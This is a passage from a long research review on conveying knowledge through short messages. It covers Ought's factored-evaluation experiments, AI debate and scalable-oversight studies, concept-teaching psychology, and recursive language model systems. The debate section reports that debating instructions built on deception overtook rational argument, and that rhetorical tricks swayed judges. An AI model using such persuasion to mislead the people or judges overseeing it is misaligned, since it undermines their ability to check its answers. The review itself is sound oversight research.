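| Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted, of 24 | False claims accepted, of 25 | Precision | Recall |
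|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| 1st | 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| 25th | 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 50th | 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Accepting every claim would give a precision of 0.49, so 0.60 is not much of an improvement.

The settings matter this much because the judges disagreed. Suppose seven people give one step 30%, 35%, 55%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The 1st percentile is just above 30%, so the step passes under both settings that use it. The 25th percentile is 45% and the median is 60%, so the step fails under the other two. Spreads this wide were common. The judges also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate for most steps was above 50% even when the claim was false.

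A better sign that the extracts were useful comes from arguments with at least one step that scored below 25% at the 25th percentile. Ought found nine among the 25 false claims but only one among the 24 true claims. If true and false claims were equally likely to have such a step, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in a hundred. Ought chose its cut-offs after seeing the data, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, but the judges seem to have found real faults in some of the false arguments.

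The material was fairly easy. The experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment and were told to choose claims that a depth-2 argument could support well. They also had to keep the claims close to what the reviews said, because the arguments were so small. Claims chosen by someone else would probably have been harder to judge.

### Praise that no sentence states

To study the mistakes, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. With these settings the judges rejected 12 true claims and accepted nine false ones, by the count in the error analysis. (The published precision implies eight.)

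Ought attributed six of the 12 rejections to ambiguous or indirect evidence. A reviewer who thinks a film is avant-garde may spend two paragraphs describing the scenes that make it so without ever using the word. Another of Ought's examples is a paragraph from a review of a film about Ruth, a decent woman who puts up with people's rudeness until she snaps. The reviewer describes an old racist at the nursing home where she works, a driver whose pickup truck belches smoke while she is stuck in traffic, and a seemingly nice man in a bar who gives away the plot of the book she is reading. Each sentence alone gives little indication of how good the film is, but the paragraph as a whole is positive.

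An expert who wants to prove that the reviewer liked this film can quote only 200 characters, enough for the passage about the truck or the one about the man in the bar. A judge who reads about the truck learns that the film has an unpleasant driver, which is true of many bad films. Adding a second scene doesn't help much, because the reviewer conveys approval by piling up details and plainly enjoying each one.

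The judges would probably have recognized the praise if they had read the paragraph and what came before it. They knew what an approving review sounds like, but the extract was too short to sound like one. Workers new to a magazine might not recognize its house style even from a whole page.

Ought listed indirect evidence as a reason for six of the 12 rejections, but it could list several reasons for each, and indirect evidence was the only reason listed for just one of the six. The other five also involved a debatable claim or an expert who had built the argument badly. Expert mistakes contributed to eight of the 12 rejections overall. The experiment shows that judges can miss praise of this kind when they see only extracts, but not how often they would miss it if the experts did their job well.

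### The high-school activists

Short quotations can also make a false claim look true. One expert claimed that a film features a group of high-school activists, and supported this with two quotations from a review, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A reader who sees only these lines could easily think the activists are teenagers. In fact the reviewer is making fun of immature people in their twenties. Other remarks in the review make this clear, such as a mention that one member of the group has graduated from college, but they are hard to condense into a short quotation.

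Ought describes the problem with two probabilities. Call the claim S, the quotation q and the full review t.

- P(S | q) > 0.6 means that someone who has read only the quotation should think the claim more than 60% likely.
- P(S | q, t) < 0.1 means that someone who has also read the review should think it less than 10% likely.

A judge who believes the claim after reading the quotation is therefore reasoning correctly from what is on the screen. Using more careful judges, or more of them, would not prevent the mistake.

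To lower the probability from 60% (odds of 3 to 2 in favour) to 10% (odds of 1 to 9), the rest of the review has to divide the odds by at least 13.5. One explicit sentence giving the activists' ages could do that. But if the correction comes from five separate hints of equal strength, each hint divides the odds by only about 1.7. A rebuttal with room for two of them would bring the judge down from 60% to about 35%, so the claim would still look quite plausible.

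In some cases, a slightly higher limit of perhaps 300 characters would have allowed a quotation long enough to correct the false impression. When the hints are scattered through a long review, raising the limit helps only gradually. An editor's knowledge is more likely to be scattered, since someone who has read a magazine for ten years has picked up thousands of weak hints and few decisive ones.

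### Pointing out what is missing

In eight of the nine wrongly accepted claims, the judges failed to notice that part of the claim had no supporting evidence.

One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. In fact, the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The subclaims were that the reviewer stressed the film's politics, stressed its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. Together they sound convincing, but the judges assumed that the politics was the reason for the excitement, which was not in any of the subclaims.

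The second expert could see the flaw but couldn't point it out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and reviewers don't list the opinions they haven't expressed. The objection "He never says he is glad about the politics" is only 44 characters long, so the obstacle was the quotation rule, not the message limit. Allowing such objections need not mean taking the second expert's word for them, since the first expert can refute a false one with a single quotation.

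House style includes many facts that no extract can show. An editor may know, for example, that the magazine never opens a review with a question. Workers could learn this only if the editor told them or if they searched every back issue.

Besides the missing evidence, complexity is another possible explanation for these mistakes. Seven of the eight claims also had steps that Ought considered too complex, so the judges may have missed the gaps because they had too much else to think about.

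Ought suggested several remedies, such as letting rebuttals include explanations, making each step simpler, building larger arguments, and having several people check every claim. It had not tried any of them and said it couldn't be confident they would work. Under the weakest-link rule, larger arguments would also have more chances to fail. If each step of a sound argument still had a 90% chance of passing, an argument with 20 steps would pass only about 12% of the time. For it to pass as often as a four-step argument, each step would need about a 98% chance.

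Ought does not seem to have published a follow-up. Evans (2020) shared the findings on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later commented there that the experiments did not seem very conclusive, and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had talked about.

### Quotations from a story the judge has not read

Other researchers later ran similar experiments, mostly using science fiction stories of about 5,000 words instead of one-page reviews. Their judges chose between two answers to a question about the story. The experts could usually explain their quotations in their own words, which the rebutters in Ought's film-review experiment couldn't do.

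Earlier work had given some evidence that well-chosen extracts could replace a full text. In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) trained programs to pick the sentences that best supported a given answer. People could answer questions correctly after reading about 20% of the passage. For a 5,000-word story, though, 20% is 1,000 words, far more than any of Ought's judges saw.

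In the first of the story experiments, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges could look at the whole story for 90 seconds. Some also got up to three extracts for each answer, each at most 250 characters long, and others got both these extracts and a written argument for each answer.

Extracts helped people answer correctly, but adding arguments didn't help further. On one large group of questions, people were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with extracts, and 71.7% with extracts and arguments. The pattern was much the same on the rest. Clicking on an extract took people to that place in the story, so they could check whether a line meant something different in context. Ought's judges couldn't do this, and it might have kept some of them from being misled in the high-school activists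 example. Each additional extract supporting an answer made people about three percentage points more likely to choose it.

A follow-up by the same group, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments in which writers could point out missing evidence. One question was about an alien ship that had captured some people, and the wrong answer was that the ship wanted to deliver them to bounty hunters. One writer countered that the story never mentions bounty hunters, the kind of objection that Ought's rules had forbidden. Overall, judges who read arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for those who had only the story and the extracts, a difference that was not statistically significant. These judges had up to five minutes with the story for each decision, so they may not have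 needed anyone to tell them what it left out.

Arguments became more useful once researchers hid the story completely from the judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited mostly university debaters and had them argue, two at a time, for opposite answers in front of a judge. Each turn could be up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software verified as exact. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

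A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a similar experiment with language models as debaters and both people and models as judges. Their software marked each quotation as verified or unverified, and a whole debate could be at most 900 words.

| Judges | Question only | One adviser | Two debaters | Whole story |
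|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in Michael and colleagues | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| People, in Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |
| Models, in Khan and colleagues | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

These results are much better than Ought's, even though the judges probably saw a smaller share of the text. In the debates between people, the judge saw quotations averaging 3.5% of the story, or about 970 characters. Ought's judges at depth 1 could each see up to 400 characters, or 8% of a 5,000-character review. So the share of the text that a judge sees is unlikely to fully explain the difference in results.

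The judges in these debates had other advantages. They read roughly 2,600 characters of explanation along with the quotations, could ask questions, and followed the whole argument. They also had two ready-made answers to compare. If a quotation was misleading, the other debater could explain why in plain words and quote another line as evidence.

Michael and colleagues made the questions difficult by leaving out any that a reader could settle with one or two sentences of context, so that a debater couldn't win with one good quotation. The judges still got 84% right, which is the strongest evidence in these experiments that short extracts can convey something spread across a long text. The extracts were mostly about plot and motive, though, and debaters can explain a character's motives much more easily than an editor can explain why a sentence sounds wrong.

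Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the debates after which judges answered wrongly, the honest debater had failed to bring up an important piece of evidence. They attributed only 4% of the mistakes, probably one debate out of 24, to an answer that was merely implicit in the story. This share is lower than Ought's six out of 12, but they sorted only the mistakes, so it doesn't show how well judges did on all the questions with implicit answers. There may have been very few such questions, because a question qualified only if every reader with unlimited time agreed on the answer.

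More quoted text did not always lead to better decisions. Single advisers quoted about 400 characters per round, slightly more than the two debaters combined, but their judges did worse. In about half of the mistakes with one adviser, the adviser was arguing for the wrong answer and the judge never got the key evidence out of them. An editor who is trying to help could still easily leave out the most important examples without noticing.

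### Extracts with and without explanations

Khan and colleagues tested whether the debaters' explanations helped the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, by letting the debaters use quotations only, arguments only, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations only, because any free text gave the debater with the wrong answer more room to persuade. It was least accurate with arguments only, which made it easier for that debater to lie. The researchers kept the arguments mainly because people find them more natural to read.

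This seems to contradict Ought's experience, where experts who could rebut only with quotations were unable to explain what was wrong. The difference probably comes from the questions. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every reader with enough time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. When a story clearly supports one answer, the honest debater can usually find a line that favours it. In Ought's experiments, misleading quotations could support a false claim while the correction was scattered over the page. Quotations alone may therefore work well for passing on evidence that is concentrated in a few places, but poorly for passing on an overall impression. None of these studies tested this directly, and the comparison by Khan and colleagues had no human judges.

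They also tried showing the model complete earlier debates with the correct answers. Four examples improved GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about six percentage points, and adding more didn't help. They gave the model no rule for judging, so it must have learned something from the examples. However, four complete debates would be far too long for a 400-character workspace.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, later confirmed that extracts only partly make up for not seeing the full text. Weaker models judged debates between stronger ones on three sets of questions about articles that the judges couldn't see, and a tool checked every quotation against the article. The judges did better than when they answered with nothing from the article, but worse than when they read it themselves.

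The judge's accuracy also depended on how hard the question was. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the judge was right after 82.5% of debates on easier questions and 65.7% on harder ones. When two advisers argued for opposite answers without responding to each other, the figures were 82.2% and 62.0%. This suggests that the judge benefited mostly from seeing the best evidence for both sides, and little from the back-and-forth. A second turn of debate didn't help the judge either, even though it revealed more of the text.

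### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Skilled debaters in any of these experiments may learn to mislead the judge. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, studied this with a model judge that saw the debate but not the story. They started with 35 sets of debating instructions, kept the ones that won most often, and had a model write new variations on them for 20 rounds. In one test, the instructions that won more debates also led the judge to the right answer more often (correlation 0.89).

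That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test had only ten questions and the researchers deliberately kept a group of inept strategies in the competition. Inept strategies lose and also give the judge very little information, which would create a strong correlation even if the good strategies were all equally informative. In another run, instructions based on deception overtook those based on rational argument in the last two rounds.

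Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, interpret the hidden-story experiments differently. They point out that debate helps less when the judge can see the passage, and suggest that some of its success comes from finding evidence rather than from checking the answer better. This is encouraging for work on short messages, where the task is to find the right lines for a person who can't read the whole text. It also means that a high score is little evidence of whether the judge could handle a concept that no line in the text explains.

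Debate can improve people's judgments even when there is no hidden text. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. The participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate of a few hundred words. A single adviser did not improve accuracy, and the results for weaker models were mixed. The judges saw no certified extracts, but they knew much less about the subjects than the debaters did, so in effect they still lacked a source.

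The way a debater presents the facts can sway people who haven't read the source. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people decide who was guilty in a detective story they knew only from a debate. Two models began by presenting true facts from the story that favoured their own side, then argued about what the facts meant. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved people's verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% CI: 2.9 to 14.2).

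The researchers kept only the debates in which the trick changed at least one model's verdict, so ordinary debates might show a smaller effect. Even so, people changed their verdicts although the facts presented were almost the same whether or not a debater used a trick.

In the most direct recent test of how much source text a judge needs, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, 2026) asked three models to find errors in machine-written text, with and without the source. On 1,100 claims, the judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, where 0.5 is chance. The best judge without the source did worse than the worst judge with it, so using a more capable judge did not make up for withholding the source.

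In a separate test, the judges needed only the most relevant 11% of the source to find 98% of the errors that they found with the whole source. This result favours short extracts, but it depends on how the researchers chose them, which was to take the parts closest to the claims under review. For a claim about the cost of building an extra floor on a house, the relevant passage will be about building costs. For the claim that a reviewer admired the film about Ruth, the closest passage might be a sentence about admiration or about the film in general, and probably not the one about the smoking pickup truck, even if that is the relevant one.

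Kumar and colleagues also found that a judge can be too quick to object when evidence is missing. They gave one model a short, accurate summary of a news article in place of the article and asked it to check the sentences of another summary. It wrongly objected to 85% of the correct sentences, compared with 31% when it had the article. A correct sentence often mentioned something that the short summary had left out, and the model apparently took the omission as a sign that the sentence was false. Ought's judges had made the opposite mistake of assuming support that wasn't there.

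Giving the judge the entire source worked well for news summaries. For summaries of long documents, it raised the score only from 0.689 to 0.700, apparently because the judge couldn't make use of that much text.

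## Experiments in passing on a concept by words or by examples

Ought's judges could not see the film review, but they already knew what praise sounds like. Psychologists have run experiments closer to the editor's problem, in which one person works out a new concept from cases and has to convey it to someone who hasn't seen them. Some of these experiments also compare using words with using examples, which none of Ought's published trials did. But few of them limited how much people could send, and most of the concepts were small and artificial.

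### Concepts that people can put into words

In *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet*, Chopra, Tessler and Goodman (2019) recruited 224 people online and paired them. In each round, the teacher clicked on 50 drawings of creatures to find out which belonged to an invented species. The teacher and the learner then chatted freely. Afterwards, they separately picked out members of the species from 50 new drawings, without being able to reread the chat.

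The 50 concepts came from five kinds of rule. The simplest depended on one feature, such as bugs without wings. Others joined features with "and", "or" or both, such as flowers with purple petals or thorns.

Learners were on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than their teachers (95% credible interval: 2.7 to 8.2), which is two or three extra mistakes in 50. They also picked up some of their teachers' misunderstandings. A learner's answers differed from their own teacher's on an average of 11.1 of the 50 creatures, compared with 13.5 for other teachers of the same concept.

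A 400-character limit would have made little difference to most explanations. Teachers generally described the species as a whole instead of listing creatures they had seen. One wrote "they have saber teeth", which takes 21 characters. The conversation after the teacher's first explanation, which contained about 63% of the messages about the concept, would be harder to reproduce in a tree of workers. Someone who doesn't understand a note can ask a sub-question, but the person who saw the 50 creatures may have left.

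Chopra and colleagues' experiment measures how much people lose by putting cases into words. It can't show whether sending a few well-chosen cases would have worked better, because the teachers didn't send examples.

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, compared teaching by words with teaching by examples. The learner had eight seconds per round to steer a character around a screen and collect objects worth +1 or −1. Each object was blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, which makes eight kinds. Only the teacher could see the values. After each of the ten rounds, some teachers sent written messages, which the learner couldn't answer, and others replayed the round while the learner watched.

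The researchers varied how complex the concept was. In the simplest concepts, one feature decided whether an object was good or bad. For example, all the blue objects might be good. Intermediate concepts depended on a combination of two features, as in "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". The hardest concepts involved all three features. At the end, learners said whether each of the eight kinds of object was good or bad.

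Words worked better overall, and their advantage grew with the complexity of the concept. The regression results for the 208 pairs imply that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with words as with demonstrations for the simplest concepts, 2.3 times as high at the middle level, and 3.6 times as high for the hardest. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on a rule simpler than the true one, though the evidence for this was weaker.

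Learners struggled with demonstrations because they had to work out the rule themselves, not because they lacked space. The rule about pink and blue shapes is 41 characters long, and a complete list of the eight kinds with their values would take about 180, so either would fit in a 400-character workspace. For house style, neither a stated rule nor a complete list is available.

### Teachers who cannot name what matters

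Words work well when both people have the same names for the relevant features. In Chopra and colleagues' experiment, learners fell furthest behind on concepts that a few teachers had described oddly. One teacher described the bugs without wings as "like a worm", and another never mentioned thorns but wrote about "sharp edge branches and some tails". The researchers couldn't tell whether these teachers were confused or the features were hard to describe.

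An earlier experiment with almost the same title, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, tested this more directly by hiding the features from some teachers. In a similar game, objects were worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on their colour and shape. These teachers could see that an object was worth −7, but not what it looked like to the learner. The highest possible total was 186, and learners' average scores were:

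| How the teacher communicated | Teacher saw colours and shapes | Teacher saw only values |
|---|---|---|
| Written messages | 100 | 59 |
| Replaying the round | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also scored 59, so messages from teachers who couldn't see the features didn't help on average, even though teachers could write as much as they liked. The drop from 100 to 59 is large, about 0.9 standard deviations. Teachers wrote, for example, "top left corner is the best", which doesn't help when the next round has different objects there. Replaying the round worked about as well as before.

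In 2023, Sumers and colleagues found the same pattern with 284 new pairs. Teachers who could see only values wrote more text than the others but conveyed less. One reported the value of every object in every round, giving about 200 labelled examples in words.

These teachers were much like an editor who can mark any sentence but can't say why, which suggests that the editor should send marked sentences instead of explanations. However, the learners in the 2020 game had to consider only four colours and three shapes, and a worker judging house style has no such short list. Demonstrations may also need shared features, but only the learner has to see them.

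Demonstrations also left out detail. In one version of the 2020 game, pink circles were worth the most, but only learners whose teachers could describe colours and shapes valued that combination correctly. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to favour circles of any colour.

People often have preferences they find hard to describe. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 non-programmers to build filters for unwanted comments on political YouTube videos. Each participant spent up to 15 minutes on each of three methods: labelling comments as examples, writing rules, and writing instructions for a language model. The researchers tested the filters on 100 comments that the participant had already labelled.

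Written instructions generally produced the best filters, mainly because they caught more of the unwanted comments. But participants found labelling the easiest method when their preferences were intuitive and ill-defined. Instruction-based filters often stopped improving within five minutes, and some participants then added misclassified comments to their instructions as examples.

This is closer to an editor's knowledge than coloured shapes are, and it suggests that people turn to examples when they can't explain any more in words. It doesn't show which message would be best for a human worker. The labelled comments went to a program that learned from labels, while the instructions went to a language model, so the methods differed in both the recipient and the content of the message.

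### Choosing which examples to send

Sumers and colleagues may have underestimated how well examples can work, because most of their teachers didn't choose examples very carefully. In the second 2023 experiment, 75% of the demonstrations achieved the highest possible score for the round. The teachers were playing well, which shows the learner what to collect but may never show which feature matters. Someone building a small teaching set might deliberately pick up a bad object for contrast. Teachers in the 2020 game could do this without penalty, but the researchers found no clear sign that they did.

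Demonstrating also shifted the work to the learner. For moderately complex concepts, teachers who gave demonstrations found the game easy, but their learners found it hard. When teachers could describe the features in words, both found it easy. Shifting work to the learner is a disadvantage in factored cognition, where the worker receiving the examples has little space to compare them.

Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues gave teachers more control over their examples, and in one experiment they strictly limited the messages. *Sharing visual teaching categories through language* (2023) summarises the research. Teachers learned to sort drawings of fish into two types, using rules such as whether the tail was taller than a certain height. Those who reached 85% accuracy prepared materials for learners they would never talk to, by writing an explanation or using sliders to create labelled example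 fish.

Without a limit, words and examples worked about equally well. Using both worked best, although teachers also sent more material when they could do so. The median learner in the first experiment was right 90% of the time with words, and 97% of the time with either examples or both.

The researchers then limited teachers to ten words or two examples. Ten words are roughly 57 characters of ordinary English, far fewer than Ought's 400. The median learner still got 87% right, but some learners had understood the message while others were guessing, so the results fell into two groups. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a very short one-way message can convey a concept the sender learned from cases.

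Moskvichev and colleagues concluded that words are more reliable when space is short. Examples seemed more likely to fail when the fish varied in four ways instead of two, while the extra variation had no clear effect on words. The evidence that words and examples differ in this way is fairly weak, though, because the ranges mostly overlap. The estimated change in the chance of getting the concept across was between −0.61 and 0.01 for examples and between −0.40 and 0.21 for words.

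In theory, the extra features shouldn't matter. A teacher could create two fish that are identical except that one has a slightly taller tail, and label them as different types. If the learner knows that a single feature decides the type, this pair shows which feature it is and where the boundary lies, however many other features the fish have. Some teachers evidently didn't come up with such a pair, or their learners didn't understand what it showed.

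An editor could try the same thing by sending a rejected sentence and a version with the smallest change that would make it acceptable. "The soup, it must be said, was cold" and "The soup was cold" differ by one phrase and take 52 characters together. A worker would know that the phrase was the problem, but not whether the editor objected to the interruption, the commas or the slightly pompous tone.

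The fish experiments also left out categories that people learn to recognize by combining several features in a way they can't describe. Moskvichev and colleagues used only rules that people could put into words, because they expected verbal teaching of the other categories to fail entirely. House style depends at least partly on knowledge that people can't describe, so these results probably overstate how well words would work for an editor.

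### Passing on finished work

People can also pass on what they have made without explaining it. Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, formed chains of people who took turns making a basket from everyday materials to carry as much rice as possible. In some chains, people could teach the next person or let them watch. In others, the next person could only examine the finished baskets.

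The baskets came to carry more rice in all these chains. People who saw only finished baskets improved as much as the others, even though they didn't copy the baskets very closely, but teaching produced sturdier baskets. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* describes other chains in which solutions improved although people didn't correctly understand why they worked. People only needed to copy the successful solutions, much as Relay players could run inherited code without understanding it.

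Some skills are harder to learn this way. In *Teaching to make stone tools*, one group of beginners watched somebody strike flakes from a stone and then tried to copy the technique. Together they made only 13 flakes of the right kind, and did worse than beginners whose teachers used speech or gestures. Beginners apparently need more help than watching provides, even though it shows them more than a finished stone would.

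Anyone can test a basket by filling it with rice. Workers could likewise pass on a program for sorting sentences and check it against the editor's marks without understanding how it works. But if they pass on only approved sentences, they can test a new sentence only against their own idea of the style. A person can also examine a whole basket, which a worker can't do with a long article.

### Language models that read rules or examples

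*Distilling Examples into Task Instructions* (Rotman, Kopilov and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of conveying the same labelled examples to language models. The models read snippets of business sales calls and decided, for instance, whether a customer was describing a problem they wanted to solve. Before each decision, a model received up to 100 labelled snippets, short summaries of them, a list of criteria, or a description. A model had written the criteria and the description after reading the labelled snippets.

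| What the model received | Average accuracy score | Tokens for 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| The snippets | 69.3 | about 25,000 |
| A summary of each snippet | 72.0 | about 12,500 |
| Criteria | 76.2 | under 600 |
| A description | 75.6 | under 200 |

The score is the percent chance that a model ranks a snippet that fits the concept higher than one that doesn't, so guessing would give 50. Tokens are the pieces of words that models read.

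Words look far better here mostly because the models performed badly when given long lists of examples. Their score on F1, another accuracy measure, fell from 71.5 with no examples to 60.7 with 100 snippets. With descriptions, the score rose only from 71.5 when the writer had seen no examples to 72.6 when the writer had seen 100. Either the descriptions left out most of the useful information in the examples, or the models could already recognize a customer's problem and had little to gain from them.

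The models were also fairly old by 2026. The strongest was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models may make better use of long lists. Even one snippet, at over 250 words on average, wouldn't fit within a human worker's 400-character limit, so that worker wouldn't face the same problem. The descriptions wouldn't fit either if they approached 200 tokens, or around 800 characters of English.

Rotman and colleagues found that smaller models did better with criteria written by larger models than with their own, but worse with the larger models' descriptions. They suggest that short, rule-like criteria depend less on the writer's style. This is a reason to try lists of criteria in notes between human workers who don't know each other, but it is weak evidence that they would work, because the study tested only two pairs of models. Capone (2026) found in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules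 from reward* that neural networks can also learn to pass on rules in eight invented symbols, but this takes extensive training that workers who have just met don't have.

### How many examples a description is worth

Because messages between workers are short, it helps to know how many examples a description can replace. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) calculated this for a simple mathematical task in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* The receiver has to predict a number by adding up d measurements, each multiplied by an unknown weight. Each example gives a set of measurements and the resulting number, with some random noise. A description gives an estimate of each weight.

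Suppose the estimates are typically off by τ, and let c = 1/τ². The more precise the description, the larger c is. If the receiver knows almost nothing beforehand, the average squared error of the predictions is:

- d/c with the description and no examples.
- d/(t − d − 1) with t examples and no description.

These are equal when t = c + d + 1. With five weights and estimates typically off by 0.1, c is 100, so the description is as useful as about 106 examples.

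This assumes that the receiver can be sure the description is about the right task. If there is a 10% chance that it isn't, the same description is worth fewer than five examples, and making it more precise barely helps. In the researchers' illustration, the average error rises from 0.05 to about 9.5, because the receiver can't tell when the description is wrong and sometimes makes very bad predictions.

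The receiver can use examples to check whether the description fits. Once the receiver has 100 examples, adding the doubtful description is worth another 83.5. A correct but incomplete description also becomes more useful when the receiver has more examples. If it covers only three of the five weights, it is worth about three examples at first, but 44 once the receiver has 100 examples to help with the other two.

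An editor's written advice is probably incomplete in this way, which is a reason to send rules and examples together. The fish experiments also suggest sending both. But a 400-character workspace has room for about three marked sentences, not 100, and the value of a doubtful description doesn't rise steadily as examples are added, so the calculation doesn't show that three sentences would be enough to check a rule. It also assumes the receiver knows that the answer is a weighted sum of five measurements, which is much more than a new worker knows about house style.

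Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models used such descriptions well. The models made too little use of very precise descriptions when they answered immediately, but most came close to the best possible predictions when they could reason first. If people are similar, a character limit would harm short but precise notes less than a time limit would.

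## Language model systems that pass references to stored text

Language models don't have to be given text 400 characters at a time. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) used a version of GPT-5 that can read 272,000 tokens at once, or about a million characters of English. That model could read all 1,000 of the editor's marked sentences in one call, with room for thousands more.

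A message limit is therefore now optional, but there are still reasons to use one. Models make more mistakes as their input gets longer, even when all of it fits in the context window, and long inputs cost more. Small steps are also easier for people to check, and they are far more practical than in 2019 because a program can call a model thousands of times without waiting for volunteers.

These systems can find and count stored examples using a judgement the model already has, or they can learn a new judgement from the examples. The two uses are easy to confuse. Most published results are about finding and counting, but an editor who wants to pass on a house style needs the system to learn a new judgement.

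### From steps that people wrote to steps that models write

Ought itself moved from human workers to models. Its 2022 primer taught programmers to build trees of questions out of language model calls. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert et al., 2023) described how to improve such programs and applied the method to questions about science. A developer starts with a trivial way of splitting the task and compares the output with known correct answers. The developer then finds the step that failed using a visual tool called ICE, splits or changes it, and tries again. Splitting helped mostly by getting the model to make better use of long texts.

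People still designed nearly all of these steps. Stuhlmüller had said that the hard part was finding a suitable program, and the developers of these systems found one by trial and error, checking the results against correct answers.

Recursive language models leave this job to the model. Zhang and colleagues' system works as follows:

1. The software stores the whole input as a variable in a Python programming session. It tells the model how long the text is and how to access it, but doesn't show it the text.
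2. The model writes code to inspect the variable, for instance by printing the first few lines or cutting the text at each line break.
3. The software runs the code and shows the model a shortened version of whatever it printed.
4. The code can also send any piece of the text to another model with a question, and store the reply in a new variable. It can do this inside a loop, so a few lines of code can ask the same question about every entry in a long list.
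5. The model keeps writing code until it marks something as the final answer. This can be a variable whose contents it has never read in full.

The variable corresponds to Ought's pointer, printing the variable is a way of unpacking it, and calling another model corresponds to asking a sub-question. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) describes a similar system in which a reference is only a few digits long, however large the object is.

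In systems without such a loop, a model writes out each request to a helper individually, so it can delegate only a few jobs before it runs out of space. A loop would make the tournament among the editor's sentences easy to program, although it would be unnecessary here. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 that each helper could read around 500,000 characters, five times the length of the whole collection.

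### Sorting and counting a long list

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, usually written OOLONG, of tasks that depend on nearly every line of a long text. Zhang and colleagues used 50 tasks from one part of it. The input is a long list of short questions, such as "What is one of the languages of the Sioux?" Each question belongs to one of six types, but the list doesn't show which. A task might be to decide whether one type is more common than another, so the model has to classify almost every question and then count. A numerical answer that is off by one scores 0.75 instead of 1.

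Zhang and colleagues also wrote 20 harder tasks, OOLONG-Pairs, in which the model has to consider nearly every pair of entries and list those that meet a condition. They tested GPT-5, with the cheaper GPT-5-mini as its helper, and Qwen3-Coder, a large open model. The costs are averages per task.

| Method | OOLONG, 131,000 tokens | Cost | OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
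| GPT-5 reading the whole text | 44.0 | $0.14 | 0.1 | $0.16 |
| GPT-5 with summaries when the text gets too long | 46.0 | $0.13 | 0.1 | $0.13 |
| GPT-5 with stored text, no helpers | 36.0 | $0.37 | 43.9 | $0.69 |
| GPT-5 with stored text and helpers | 56.0 | $0.43 | 58.0 | $0.33 |
| GPT-5 with three levels of helpers | 58.0 | $0.51 | 76.0 | $0.39 |
| Qwen3-Coder reading the whole text | 36.0 | $0.06 | 0.1 | $0.05 |
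| Qwen3-Coder with stored text and helpers | 48.0 | $0.61 | 23.1 | $1.02 |
| Qwen3-Coder with two levels of helpers | 26.0 | $1.03 | 19.0 | $1.61 |

On OOLONG, GPT-5 scored 12 points higher with stored text and helpers, or six more correct answers out of 50, at about three times the cost. A few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised the average cost considerably. The improvement on OOLONG-Pairs is much larger. GPT-5 can easily read 32,000 tokens, but it can't keep track of all the pairs without writing a program.

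The comparison with summaries is less informative because, to save money, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, to write GPT-5's summaries.

The row without helpers is the most relevant to an editor's examples. On OOLONG, GPT-5 did worse with stored text alone than when it read the list directly. Code can fetch and count entries, but it can't classify them by question type. In some runs without helpers, the models resorted to keyword searches. A program would be doing the same with house style if it searched for "it must be said" instead of whatever the editor actually dislikes.

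Qwen3-Coder performed worse with more levels of helpers. It often made coding errors, and its helpers made the same kinds of errors when they had to write code too. It also made thousands of calls for basic tasks until Zhang and colleagues added a warning to its instructions.

### The judgement that the model already has

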